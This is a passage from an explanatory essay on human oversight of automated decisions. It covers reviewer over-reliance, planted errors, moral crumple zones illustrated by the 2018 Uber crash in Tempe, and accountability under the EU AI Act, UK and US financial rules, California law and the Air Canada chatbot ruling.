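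The best-supported remedy is to have people make a preliminary decision before they see the AI's answer. Green lists it among the promising options, and *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that it reduces over-reliance. A related approach is to break the task into smaller questions. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, people who answered such questions without seeing the model's answers did not show the same one-sided pattern. An insurer could ask a reviewer where the water came from and what the policy says about it before revealing the proposed denial.

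The remedy reduces reliance on good advice as well as bad. In the diagnosis trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors who answered first did worse on the final diagnosis. Answering first also takes time that a reviewer with 101 seconds per claim doesn't have. The insurer could more realistically use it for the 1,000 claims it escalates, where the reviewer has almost 17 minutes for each.

### Reasons for agreement as well as disagreement

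Many organisations ask reviewers for a written reason only when they reject a proposal. Allegheny County requires a written justification and a supervisor's approval for overrides, and Green says researchers should evaluate this practice. It is a concern because, in an experiment by Beck and colleagues, requiring extra work for corrections led people to accept more errors.

Asking reviewers for a reason whether they agree or disagree would remove this penalty on disagreement. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) recommends that people in high-stakes settings justify their decisions in their own words, but it offers no new data. There is more direct evidence for making disagreement easier than for making agreement harder. Reviewers could also paste the same sentence into every file.

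If writing a reason takes 30 seconds, doing so for all 10,000 claims would take 30% of the reviewers' time and leave 71 seconds to examine each claim. Writing reasons for just the 1,000 escalated claims would take only 3%. A useful reason includes something the reviewer could have learned only by examining the claim, such as the date of the policy wording she relied on.

### Planted errors

The insurer could also mix proposals that it knows to be wrong into the queue and remove them before any letters go out. This can reveal much that approval rates don't. In Anthropic's test with dangerous commands, for example, only 13.6% of testers refused them.

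A reviewer could catch every planted error by rejecting everything. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) therefore argues that tests must measure both whether people catch errors and whether they leave correct output alone. The insurer would need to include in its test proposals its auditors have confirmed are correct.

If a reviewer gets 20 planted errors in a week and catches eight, her true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 61%. That range is too wide to judge her performance. After five weeks at the same rate, it narrows to about 31% to 50%.

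Planted errors might also make reviewers more careful, if they know about them. A reviewer sees about 62 real errors a week. If one wrong approval in 50 would otherwise be discovered, adding 20 planted errors raises the chance that any given wrong approval is discovered to about one in four. In the model by Holstein and colleagues, this makes checking more worthwhile without a harsher penalty. But the planted errors have to resemble the real ones. If they are all mismatched invoices, reviewers will learn to check invoices. And if a reviewer could find an error only by reading a document she has no time to open, the insurer learns about her workload when she misses it.

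### Protected review time

Beck and colleagues cite research which found that time limits make people rely more on an AI system's suggestions. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, adds that productivity targets can make it rational to get into the habit of accepting them. In his own research, people came to rely more on systems that gave them direct answers, and then became worse at noticing even obvious errors. Reviewers may therefore be less careful after six months than in their first week, which is one reason to be cautious about remedies tested only in a single session.

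A minimum time per claim is easy to enforce, but a reviewer can evade it by leaving a file open while she does something else. Dropping the daily target would be better, because a slow, careful review would then not count against her. Making her answerable doesn't give her more time, so without the target the insurer would have to hire more reviewers or give them fewer claims.

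## People blamed for decisions they could not control

A careful reviewer with too little time will still sign off on some wrong decisions. An insurer that punishes her for them is blaming someone who could hardly have done better. An AI system can also cause harm for which nobody seems to deserve blame.

The idea of a responsibility gap comes from Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004). We traditionally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible for what it does. Matthias argued that neither can in principle predict the behaviour of a machine that learns, so it would be wrong to hold them responsible for it. Society could either stop using such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or face harms that traditional ideas of responsibility do not cover.

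*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes the opposite failure, in which people assign responsibility to someone who had limited control over an automated system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology. EPIC, an organisation that promotes ethnography, notes in its summary of Elish's work that this can happen by accident or by design.

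### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually set two conditions for blaming someone for a harm. The person must have had enough control to prevent it, and must have known, or been able to know, that it might happen. A responsibility gap occurs when nobody meets both conditions, and a moral crumple zone occurs when a person who doesn't meet them is blamed.

People can meet the conditions to different degrees. The reviewer of the flooded kitchen claim had some control, because she could have rejected the proposed denial. But the outdated list on her screen gave her no reason to reject it, so blaming her would make her a moral crumple zone.

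Prior review makes this kind of blame likely because it puts a reviewer's name on every decision. At the fictional insurer, the eight reviewers sign 300 wrong decisions a week, or about 37 each. If the head of claims reprimanded them for every one, each reviewer would receive about seven reprimands a day, however hard they worked.

After-the-fact audit is more likely to look like a responsibility gap, because about 480 wrong decisions remain each week and nobody has read most of them. Escalation can both leave a gap and put unfair blame on a person. Nobody saw the 200 wrong decisions that passed on their confidence score, while a team leader with 14 seconds to veto each decision would be easy to blame.

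According to Chiodo and colleagues, shared decision-making between a person and a machine tends to leave a gap in responsibility, because a long exchange makes it hard to tell which contribution mattered. But a doctor who signs a diagnosis worked out with a machine may still take the blame for the machine's mistakes as well as their own.

### The test car in Tempe

The best-documented case of a person blamed for an automated system's failure began on the evening of 18 March 2018, when a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's software was driving. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was in the driver's seat, and her job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency. This was a form of escalation that depended entirely on the person monitoring, because the car would carry on if she did nothing.

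The timings in the table come from the US National Transportation Safety Board's report on its investigation of the crash, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | Car and software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | The car is travelling at about 44 mph | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | The software detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
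| 5.2 to 2.5 | The classification switches between "vehicle" and "other", then changes to "bicycle" | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | The software registers an unknown object partly in the car's lane and plans to steer around it | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | The software identifies an emergency and suppresses braking for one second | Still looking down |
| About 1 | Braking is still suppressed | Looks up |
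| 0.2 | An alarm sounds, and the software plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | The software disengages | Starts to steer left |
| 0 | The car hits Herzberg at 39 mph | Brakes 0.7 seconds later |

The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, because its design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded its record of where she had been, so it could not detect that she was walking into the car's path.

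Uber had added the one-second pause in braking because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The pause gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the car did not alert the operator when the pause began. By the time the pause ended, the car could no longer avoid Herzberg within the braking limit Uber had set. The design did not allow hard braking just to make a crash less severe.

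The car, a Volvo, had its own emergency braking system, which Uber switched off whenever its software was driving. Uber and Volvo thought the two systems' radars would probably interfere with each other, and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, assuming ideal sensors. Its system avoided her in 17 and reduced the impact speed to less than 10 mph in the other three.

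### What the operator could have done

Vasquez's phone streamed a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, once for 26.5 seconds without a break. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's data showed no such activity. According to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023), her lawyers later said the show was playing on a phone on the passenger seat while she looked at a messaging program for Uber's staff on a work phone on her knee.

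Chiodo and colleagues emphasise that the alarm gave the operator only 0.2 seconds, roughly a human reaction time. That is a fair criticism of it, but her job was to watch the road without waiting for an alarm. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding in time to prevent the crash.

This calculation assumes that a person could have seen Herzberg in the dark. Investigators who visited the road at the same time of night could see much better than the car's video suggested. Herzberg appears in the video only about two seconds before the impact, which seems to favour the operator, but in a police test, an officer driving the car slowly could make out a person at the edge of the road from 637 feet before the impact point.

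Vasquez could probably have prevented the death if she had been watching the road, so she is not a pure example of a moral crumple zone.

But Uber had more control and more warning than she did. About five months before the crash, it had replaced its two-person crews with single operators, so nobody else was in the car to notice the danger or remind her to look up. Uber had cameras pointing at its operators but rarely reviewed the recordings, and investigators found no evidence that anyone had checked hers. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 operators breaking its ban on phone use, and half of them lost their jobs.

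The NTSB describes humans as "very poor" at monitoring automation for failures, and says they get worse as failures become rarer. Vasquez had completed the same route 73 times with the software driving. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road and the software as the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. Other contributing factors were Herzberg's decision to cross there, which drugs may have affected, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

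### Who faced legal consequences

The local county attorney's office had worked with Uber before, so another county's attorney, Sheila Polk, reviewed the case. In a letter to the local office, Polk (2019) reported finding "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber. She gave no reasons in the letter. She returned the case and recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat should have seen.

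Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. NHPR reports that the prosecutor said she had "one job and one job only", which was to keep her eyes on the road. Her lawyer argued that Uber should share the blame because it had sent her out without a second employee.

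*The Reckless Tolerance of Unsafe Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (Stamp, 2024) argues that prosecutors should have charged Uber with negligent homicide too. Arizona's courts and legislators have supported criminal penalties for companies guilty of that offence. The plea deal meant that no criminal court considered how far Uber had contributed to the death.

Chiodo and colleagues go further and write that "both criminal and civil liability fell on the Uber employee". They cite Stamp, who makes the narrower claim that the employee bore sole criminal responsibility. The public record does not support the claim about civil liability. *Uber Settles With Family of Victim Killed in Self-Driving Car Accident* (Vanian, 2018) reported that, eleven days after the crash, a lawyer for Herzberg's husband and daughter said the matter had "been resolved". The lawyer did not disclose the terms, and Uber declined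 to comment. Courthouse News' *Lawyer for Victim's Family Says Matter With Uber 'Resolved'* found no indication that the relatives had sued the company.

The relatives settled with Uber, and neither report mentions a claim against Vasquez. The settlement does not mean that a court held Uber liable. The husband and daughter also sought $10 million from the city of Tempe, according to Insurance Journal's *Relatives of Woman Killed in Arizona Uber Crash File $10M Claim* (2019). They said the city had created a danger by laying a brick path across the median, where people were not supposed to cross.

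Chiodo and colleagues also overstate their case when they say that the law failed to hold Uber accountable "in any way or form". Uber had to answer questions from federal investigators, who published their criticisms, and Arizona's governor suspended its testing. The legal scholar Phillip Morgan pointed out that dropping the criminal case did not free Uber from every kind of legal liability (in *Autonomous driving, accidents and fatalities…where does responsibility lie?*).

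More accurately, only the operator received a criminal punishment. That is still a serious complaint, because a conviction is a public finding that someone was to blame, while a confidential settlement lets a company pay without anyone deciding whether it did wrong.

### Whether anyone had meaningful control

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven have proposed a test for whether people have meaningful control over an automated system. Baum and colleagues summarise its two conditions:

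- Tracking: the system's behaviour varies with the relevant reasons of the relevant people, so that it would act differently if those reasons were different.
- Tracing: at least one person involved in designing or operating the system understands what it can do and is suitably placed to take moral responsibility for it.

We can check for tracking by imagining the same drive without Herzberg. The car would have behaved in much the same way until about 1.5 seconds before the impact. The actual car was slowing slightly, but only because it was going to turn right at the next junction. For about four seconds after the software detected her, the car's driving did not track her presence, which was the best reason anyone had to brake.

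The test does not specify whose reasons should count. The car tracked one of Uber's reasons, because the pause in braking served the company's aim of avoiding false alarms. But a pedestrian would not have considered that a good enough reason to delay braking.

Baum and colleagues also use Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's distinction between proximal reasons, which concern a single action, and distal reasons, such as broader plans and values. A self-driving car might slow down and merge perfectly but still fail to track its driver's plan to get home safely rather than quickly. Similarly, the insurer's system correctly applied the exclusion on its list, but its proposal did not depend on what the policyholder's contract said. The system therefore failed to track the insurer's commitment to pay valid claims.

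Uber comes closer to meeting the tracing condition. Some of its engineers understood the pause in braking because they had designed it, and its managers had decided to use single operators. However, the division that ran the tests had no dedicated safety manager. Its head of operations also did that job, without experience in safety management. Vasquez is further from meeting the condition, because she was trained to use the software but did not decide how it would brake.

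On this account, nobody had meaningful control over the car, because it failed the tracking condition. Some people could still explain why Uber had put it on a public road in that state, so the lack of control during the drive did not leave a gap in responsibility.

### Four conditions for an overseer

Sterz and colleagues set four conditions for an effective overseer: understanding, power to intervene, self-control and suitable intentions. Vasquez met some of these conditions better than others.

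She had the power to intervene, since she could have taken control of the car immediately by braking, steering or pressing a knob. She also had a reasonable understanding of the software. Uber had taught her its limitations, and the NTSB did not consider a lack of knowledge a factor in the crash. But she did not know what was happening on the road, because she was looking down.

Her intentions are harder to judge. If she was watching television, her intention conflicted with the purpose of her job. If her lawyers were right about the work messages, she may have been trying to do another part of her job. Either way, she did not have the self-control to keep watching the road.

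An unmet condition makes oversight ineffective but does not by itself show who is to blame. An overseer who had no power to intervene has a good excuse, while one who had the power but chose to watch a show does not. An overseer who lacked self-control can have a partial excuse, because few people could stay alert through hours of uneventful driving, and Uber chose to rely on its overseers to do so.

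The reviewer of the kitchen claim has a better excuse than Vasquez, because she looked at what the insurer showed her and it was wrong. *Keeping an Eye on AI* warns that poorly designed oversight can create an illusion of control by giving people the responsibility to prevent harm but not the agency to do so. This warning fits the reviewer well but Vasquez only in part.

### How observers divide the blame

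Members of the public may not apply any of these conditions when they hear about an accident. Awad and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, asked people to consider imaginary crashes in which a car with two drivers killed a pedestrian. In some cars, a human and a machine shared control. When only one driver made a mistake, people blamed that driver more, whether human or machine. When both made mistakes, people put less blame on the machine.

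The operator and the software both made mistakes in Tempe, so these results suggest that the public would have focused on the operator and given too little attention to the software. However, the participants were judging hypothetical cases, while a jury in a real trial could also hear evidence about the missing second operator and the disabled brakes.

Blame can also depend on how an employer organises the work. In the mock-juror study described earlier, the radiologist missed the same brain bleed in both versions, but the share of jurors who found a breach of duty was about 22 percentage points lower when the radiologist read the scan both before and after seeing the AI result, rather than only after. If the hospital chooses the procedure, the radiologist's share of the blame may depend on someone else's decision.

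The jurors judged only the radiologist, so the experiment cannot show how they would have divided the blame between the radiologist and the software's maker. A related finding is that jurors are harsher on radiologists who disagree with an AI system that has detected an abnormality. This suggests that an AI system can add to a person's blame, because its correct answer becomes evidence against whoever overruled it.

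### Too many people to blame

In *AI and Responsibility*, the philosopher Maximilian Kiener argues that many people are usually responsible when AI causes harm, and that the difficulty is how to deal with so many of them in practice. He thinks responsibility gaps are the wrong thing to worry about.

The Tempe crash supports this view. Matthias's argument depends on makers and operators being unable to predict what a machine will do. Uber may not have been able to predict that its software would mistake Herzberg for a vehicle and then for a bicycle, but it only needed to expect that somebody would cross away from a crosswalk and that the software might not handle it.

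It had plenty of reason to expect this. Its cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and its operators had encountered people crossing in the middle of the road. It had even used motorised dummies to train operators to watch for such pedestrians. Being unable to predict a machine's exact behaviour is therefore a weak excuse when the general kind of failure is foreseeable.

The insurer's 200 unseen errors a week were foreseeable in the same general way, so they seem to be nobody's responsibility only if we look for a person who read each claim.

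Kiener's argument is less reassuring about moral crumple zones, because when a dozen people each deserve some of the blame, people are tempted to give all of it to the one whose mistake is easiest to see. A video of an operator looking at her lap is much easier to understand than a series of decisions about braking limits and staffing. Investigators can correct for this only if they keep looking after they find the first person at fault.

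### Agreeing to the job

Someone who thinks overseers should be held responsible could reply that they accepted some of the blame when they accepted the role. Vasquez had completed a three-week training programme, and nobody forced her to look down. Uber was paying her to watch the road and had told its operators not to use their phones. Baum and colleagues also connect what people must answer for with the duties of their role.

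This is a good reason to blame her for breaking the phone ban, which any operator could have obeyed, but a poor reason to blame someone for failing at a task that hardly anyone could do reliably. A security guard who agrees to stay awake for three nights has made a foolish promise, but an employer who relies on it shares the blame if the guard falls asleep.

The job also changed after Vasquez took it. When she began training, Uber put two people in each test car, and she was learning to be the one who recorded unusual events. In October 2017 it began training her as a sole operator instead. She could have objected or resigned, but her agreement to work in a team did not cover working alone.

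The insurer's reviewers accept a duty to make the checks they can make in 101 seconds, and to speak up if the job needs checks they have no time for. They do not take on the blame for an outdated list just by accepting a job that requires them to use it. If a reviewer has warned her manager that the list has no date and the manager has done nothing, the manager deserves more of the blame.

Nine months after the crash, Uber resumed testing with two people in each car. It had installed cameras to alert any operator who looked away from the road for several seconds and to send a report to a supervisor. It had also cut the maximum time in the driver's seat from ten hours a shift to four. Under those conditions, an operator who agreed to watch the road would have had a much better chance of doing so.

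## What managers, boards and suppliers answer for

Only managers could give Uber's operators a second crew member or a shorter shift. The fictional insurer's reviewers have no say in which oversight mode they work under. If the insurer moved from escalation to after-the-fact audit, with the same AI system and the same eight people, the wrong decisions left each week would rise from 260 to about 480. That is more than 11,000 extra errors a year. The reviewers could not prevent them by trying harder, because they would already be catching every error in their sample.

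### Choosing the mode

Chiodo and colleagues mention the term "human-in-command" for people who make the high-level decisions about how an automated system works. At the insurer, this is the head of claims, who chooses the mode of oversight with the operations director's approval. Neither of them can say much about a claim for one flooded kitchen, but both should be able to explain why the insurer uses escalation, how many errors they expected it to leave, and which alternatives they rejected. They could reasonably answer that they had eight reviewers and that prior review or audit would have left more errors, but not that the software came with escalation switched on.

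People can also change the mode of oversight without noticing. Suppose the insurer uses prior review, four of the eight reviewers leave, and the finance director freezes hiring. The time available to review each claim falls from 101 seconds to about 50. The written policy is the same and someone still signs every denial, but the reviewers now catch fewer errors. The finance director should have to explain this if someone warned him what the freeze would do. If nobody did, the head of claims has more to explain.

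### Three legal forms of overseer

Goldenfein, in *Three legal forms of human oversight of AI and ADM*, argues that researchers wrongly treat human oversight as one thing. ("ADM" stands for automated decision-making.) He distinguishes three roles that the law can require an overseer to fill, each with a different relationship to the organisation that controls the system:

- A final decision-maker. The insurer's reviewers under prior review seem to fit this description.
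- A system operator. Rafaela Vasquez, who sat behind the wheel of Uber's test car, is probably an example.
- A supply chain input. This might be someone at an outside firm who checks a system's outputs for a fee, and whose name the policyholder never learns.

Goldenfein's main claim is that rules requiring oversight also give managers a way to balance legal compliance against efficiency, and to distribute accountability and liability. For example, the insurer could employ its own reviewers and expect each to justify their decisions. Or it could pay a contractor for each claim checked, under a contract that makes the contractor cover the cost of mistakes. A person would look at every claim in both cases, but different people would answer for the errors.

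Riikka Koulu had already given a similar warning about EU policy in *Proceduralizing control and discretion*. She suggests that human oversight appeals to lawmakers because it is easy to implement and observe. She fears that it could become "an empty procedural shell" that justifies automation without protecting anyone's rights.

Goldenfein also overstates the evidence when he writes that studies consistently find that oversight does not improve a system's performance. The 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found gains on tasks that people did better than the AI system. But his claim about liability does not depend on this, since managers could use oversight to shift blame even if it also caught some errors.

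It is harder to show that managers choose an arrangement for that reason. An insurer might hire a contractor simply because it is cheaper. The contract and staffing would be better evidence than stated intentions. If the insurer made its reviewers or contractors answer for more errors without giving them more time or authority, Goldenfein's explanation would look likely.

### Suppliers and deployers in the AI Act

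The EU's AI Act divides oversight of "high-risk" systems between the provider and the deployer. Annex III of the Act lists some of these systems, including those that screen job applicants, assess people's creditworthiness, or price life and health insurance. Deciding a flood claim does not appear to be on the list, so an employer that buys recruitment software is a better example than the fictional insurer.

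Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate, the design must enable the overseers to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse an output;
- interrupt the system, for example with a stop button.

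Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also use the system according to the provider's instructions and monitor how it works. The deployer can still decide how to organise its own staff.

The table applies this division to problems that a recruiter might have with the software.

| Problem | Who mainly answers | Reason |
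|---|---|---|
| The software gives no way to reverse a rejection | Provider | Overriding an output must be possible |
| The instructions don't mention that scores are unreliable for career changers | Provider | Overseers must be able to understand the system's limitations |
| The recruiter never received any training | Employer | Overseers must be trained |
| The recruiter needs a manager's permission to override a score | Employer | Overseers must have authority |
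| The recruiter has ten seconds for each applicant | Employer | Overseers must have support |

The last row is less certain than the others, because "support" is vague and the Act sets no minimum time. Under Article 14, the provider is also expected to identify oversight measures for the deployer to carry out. The provider would share the blame if it had advertised the software as needing only ten seconds of human attention per applicant.

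An employer that develops and uses its own recruitment software has both sets of duties. Under the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Act covers providers that sell into the EU from other countries, so moving the supplier abroad does not avoid these duties.

Articles 14 and 26 place their duties on companies. A recruiter who oversees the software badly has not personally broken either article, and neither has the manager who gave the recruiter ten seconds per applicant. A regulator therefore knows which company to question, but the company decides which of its managers must explain the oversight arrangement internally.

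The division of responsibility between supplier and user is less settled for AI agents. UK data protection law places most duties on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (Rijo, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the ICO asked companies for evidence on accountability and on who counts as the controller when agents handle personal data. The answers will inform a statutory code on AI and automated decisions, which the ICO will take into account when it enforces the law.

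### Whether a routine approver counts as oversight

Baum and Laux argue that a person who routinely approves decisions does not provide the ability to monitor and intervene that Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires. They contrast Article 14 with Article 22 of the GDPR, whose wording concerns only whether a person took part in the decision. In their view, people may be better protected when someone monitors the system well and can stop it than when someone must approve each decision and approves them all.

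The insurer's example shows why approving cases one by one can be inadequate. Last year's list of exclusions causes ten wrong denials a week. Under prior review, each of the eight reviewers would see about one of these among 1,250 claims. Even a reviewer who thought her case looked odd would have little reason to suspect the list. Someone watching the totals would have a better chance of noticing the extra flood denials. The reviewers also cannot suspend the system, which only the head of claims can do.

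However, when a system identifies people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, Article 14 itself generally bars the deployer from acting on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Those people are in the loop in the narrow sense, which counts against the view that oversight is always an on-the-loop role.

Baum and Laux could reply that the Act requires this confirmation in addition to the other measures, including monitoring and the power to intervene. They also accept that one person can have both roles. The reply works, but it supports the more modest conclusion that approving decisions can be part of oversight under Article 14, though it is rarely enough by itself.

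Two other points weaken the contrast with the GDPR. Regulators and the Amsterdam court have already refused to count token reviewers under Article 22, whatever its wording. Baum and Laux's argument is also better evidence of what good oversight involves than of how a court would read the law, because they are not trying to interpret the AI Act's own terms.

If the approving recruiter is the only person watching for patterns, Baum and Laux suggest designing the system to show approvers when their judgements differ from an independent benchmark. For instance, the recruiter might learn that an independent panel had shortlisted a third of the applicants she rejected. Only the provider can build this into the software, but the employer would have to pay for the panel.

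### Duties that do not apply yet

Articles 14 and 26 of the European Union's AI Act were due to apply to Annex III systems from August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July and postponed this to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028.

When a company puts a high-risk system into service before the relevant date, the Act's rules for such systems generally apply only if the design later changes significantly. An employer that installed recruitment software in November 2027 could therefore avoid Article 26 for years by leaving the design alone. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

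The same regulation made it possible to fine companies that breach certain duties to help each other. One of these duties requires a provider and its component suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. This matters for oversight because a provider can hardly explain a system's limits to its customers if it doesn't know the limits of the model inside.

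Providers also lack detailed technical standards. The EU presumes that a system complies with the Act's requirements if it follows the official standards. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They have published one standard, on quality management, and are still working on the rest, including the one on human oversight. Until they finish, each provider must work out what "effectively" means, and its customers will find it hard to judge whether it has done so.

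### A senior manager with a name

British financial regulators can hold individual managers responsible, whereas the AI Act leaves that to the company. Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which began with banks in 2016 and later expanded to insurers, each senior manager has a written statement of the areas they are responsible for. If the firm breaks a rule in one of those areas, the regulator can take action against that manager personally. It must show that the manager did not take the steps a person in that position could reasonably have taken to prevent the breach.

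If the fictional insurer were British, its operations director might be the senior manager responsible for claims. She would not be liable for every wrong denial, but if the errors amounted to a breach, the regulator could ask whether she knew how many errors the insurer's oversight mode left uncorrected, whether she had approved the threshold, and what she did when the auditors reported a 5% error rate. If the insurer had never sampled its decisions, she would have very little evidence to support her answers.

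This regime avoids the main unfairness of the moral crumple zone, because the named person has power over staffing and procedures. It could still be unfair to her if the board had refused her request for more reviewers. The test of reasonable steps should protect her in that case, provided she made the request in writing.

What counts as reasonable is less clear for AI. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard says UK regulators do not propose to write AI-specific rules for financial services, because they think existing rules already cover AI. Many of those who gave evidence to a committee of MPs found the expectations on senior managers unclear, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services*. In January 2026 the committee recommended that the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) publish practical guidance on individual accountability by the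 end of the year, as Linklaters' *FCA set deadline for giving UK firms more AI guidance* describes.

In October the FCA published *AI in financial services* (2026), which gives examples of good and poor practice. In November Rundle complained in *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026) that the findings do little to clarify what the regulator expects.

The regulators' reluctance to set out detailed steps for AI has some merit, because a list would soon be out of date and managers might follow it instead of looking at their own systems. But a manager who risks a personal penalty needs some idea of the standard. The FCA could help by explaining how it would judge a few realistic cases, such as a director who accepted 200 unseen errors a week because she had only eight reviewers.

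### American guidance on banks' models

US bank regulators have taken a softer approach. From 2011 they used a document known as SR 11-7 to explain how banks should manage "model risk", the risk of losses from relying on a flawed or misused model. In April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced it with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which mainly concerns banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

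Banks do not have to follow the guidance, and the agencies state that they will not criticise a bank for failing to comply with it. They can still act if poor management of model risk leads to a breach of the law or to "unsafe or unsound practices".

The guidance also excludes generative AI and AI agents, which the agencies describe as new and rapidly evolving. It covers a conventional machine-learning model that scores loan applications, but not an agent that reads an applicant's documents, asks questions and recommends a decision, although the agent's behaviour is probably harder to predict. The agencies expect banks to use their general risk management to determine the controls for generative AI and agents.

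For the models it does cover, the guidance calls for "effective challenge" by experts who know enough to criticise the model, are independent enough to stay objective, and have enough standing in the organisation to get it changed. The insurer's reviewers might develop the expertise, but they have neither the independence nor the standing. They can only refuse one proposal at a time, so they cannot effectively challenge the model behind the proposals.

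The guidance also recommends naming the individuals responsible for each stage of a model's life, from development to monitoring. If a bank buys a model, the supplier may keep the code, data and method secret. The agencies still expect the bank to have someone validate the model and to compare its outputs with actual outcomes. The bank can make this comparison without seeing the code, for example by checking how many of the borrowers given a 2% chance of defaulting did default.

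The 2011 document described a role for the board of directors. The governance section of the new one does not mention the board. A bank's directors still have their general duties, but a supervisor who wanted to ask them about a model would have less to cite in the new document.

### Blaming the AI system

Other rules prevent organisations from blaming the AI. Under section 1714.46 of California's *Civil Code*, which took effect in January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used AI that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

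The law began as bill AB 316. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) found no defendant who had succeeded with this argument, which the bill would rule out. Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, worried that courts might read the bill as excluding all evidence of how an AI system had behaved. The California Senate Rules Committee's *AB 316* (2025) notes that senators amended the bill in September 2025 to clarify which defences and evidence remained available.

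A defendant still has substantial defences. It can dispute that its system caused the harm, argue that the harm was unforeseeable, or show that someone else was partly at fault. The person suing still has to prove the rest of the case.

A company cannot argue that its system acted by itself, but it can use the partly similar defence that nobody could have predicted what the system would do. Matthias made much the same point about learning machines in 2004. This defence is easier to answer, because a claimant can point to earlier complaints or test results that showed the same kind of failure. A company that had estimated its error rate at 5% could not easily claim that errors were a surprise, though this could also discourage companies from measuring their errors.

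A deployer and its supplier can each argue in their defence that the other was at fault. This defence is less useful when a company blames its own reviewer, because employers generally have to pay for harm that their employees negligently cause at work. The company may not have to pay if the reviewer works for an outside contractor. This gives it one more reason to buy its oversight from a contractor, as Goldenfein's account would predict.

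Air Canada made the best-known attempt to blame a machine. In 2022 its chatbot told Jake Moffatt, who was travelling to his grandmother's funeral, that he could buy a full-price ticket and apply for a bereavement discount afterwards. He actually had to apply before the flight, as a page the chatbot linked to explained, and the airline refused the discount. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's account, the airline argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions".

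In February 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia held an airline responsible for inaccurate information its chatbot gave a customer, Moffatt. Thompson (2024), in *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*, explains that the airline owed chatbot users a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The tribunal saw no difference between a chatbot and an ordinary web page, since the airline was responsible for everything on its website. It also did not expect customers to check one part of the site against another. It awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, and interest and fees brought the total to C$812.02.

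The ruling has limited legal weight because, as Business Law Today points out, it came from a tribunal and not a court. It also concerned wrong information, and denying someone a loan or a claim may raise different legal questions. But the reasoning is hard to fault. If the airline's argument had succeeded, a company could have avoided responsibility for a false statement by having a chatbot make it, and the customer would have had nobody to sue.

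The California law and the ruling settle who answers to the injured person, but not who is responsible within the company. Air Canada could pay Moffatt without finding out who had approved the chatbot or whether anyone had tested what it told customers about refunds.

### What a board has to check

A company's board of directors is usually the last internal body that can demand an explanation. Many boards rely on procedures such as approval forms, lists of models, audit trails and rules about human oversight. In *Board Oversight of AI*, Erpenbach argues that these procedures are necessary but not enough to fulfil the board's duty.

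Her reason is that a system's role can change while its paperwork stays in order. The board may have approved a tool to advise staff, who over time start to defer to it and sign off its advice as a formality. A company may start ranking documents with a tool meant to summarise them. Or the supplier may release a routine update that changes how the system behaves, and nobody reviews the system again. The directors then answer for a system that no longer does the job they approved.

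Suppose an employer buys the document tool to summarise job applications, and a manager starts using it to rank the applicants. Under the AI Act, an organisation that changes a system's purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk can become its provider. Once the rules apply, the employer could take on the supplier's duties under Article 14 without anyone having decided that it should.

Erpenbach recommends what she calls functional continuity review. The company would periodically check whether each system still influences the same decisions and carries the same risk as when the board approved it. Major updates, new suppliers and new connections to other software could lead the board to reconsider its approval. Reports to the board would describe the decisions a system now affects as well as its technical details.

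A director could reply that no board can do this. If the insurer uses 60 AI systems and its board spends half an hour on AI at each of its six meetings a year, each system gets three minutes a year. Most directors are not engineers, and they appoint managers so that they don't have to inspect the company's tools themselves. A board that tried to inspect them might do it badly, and would have less time for matters only it can decide.

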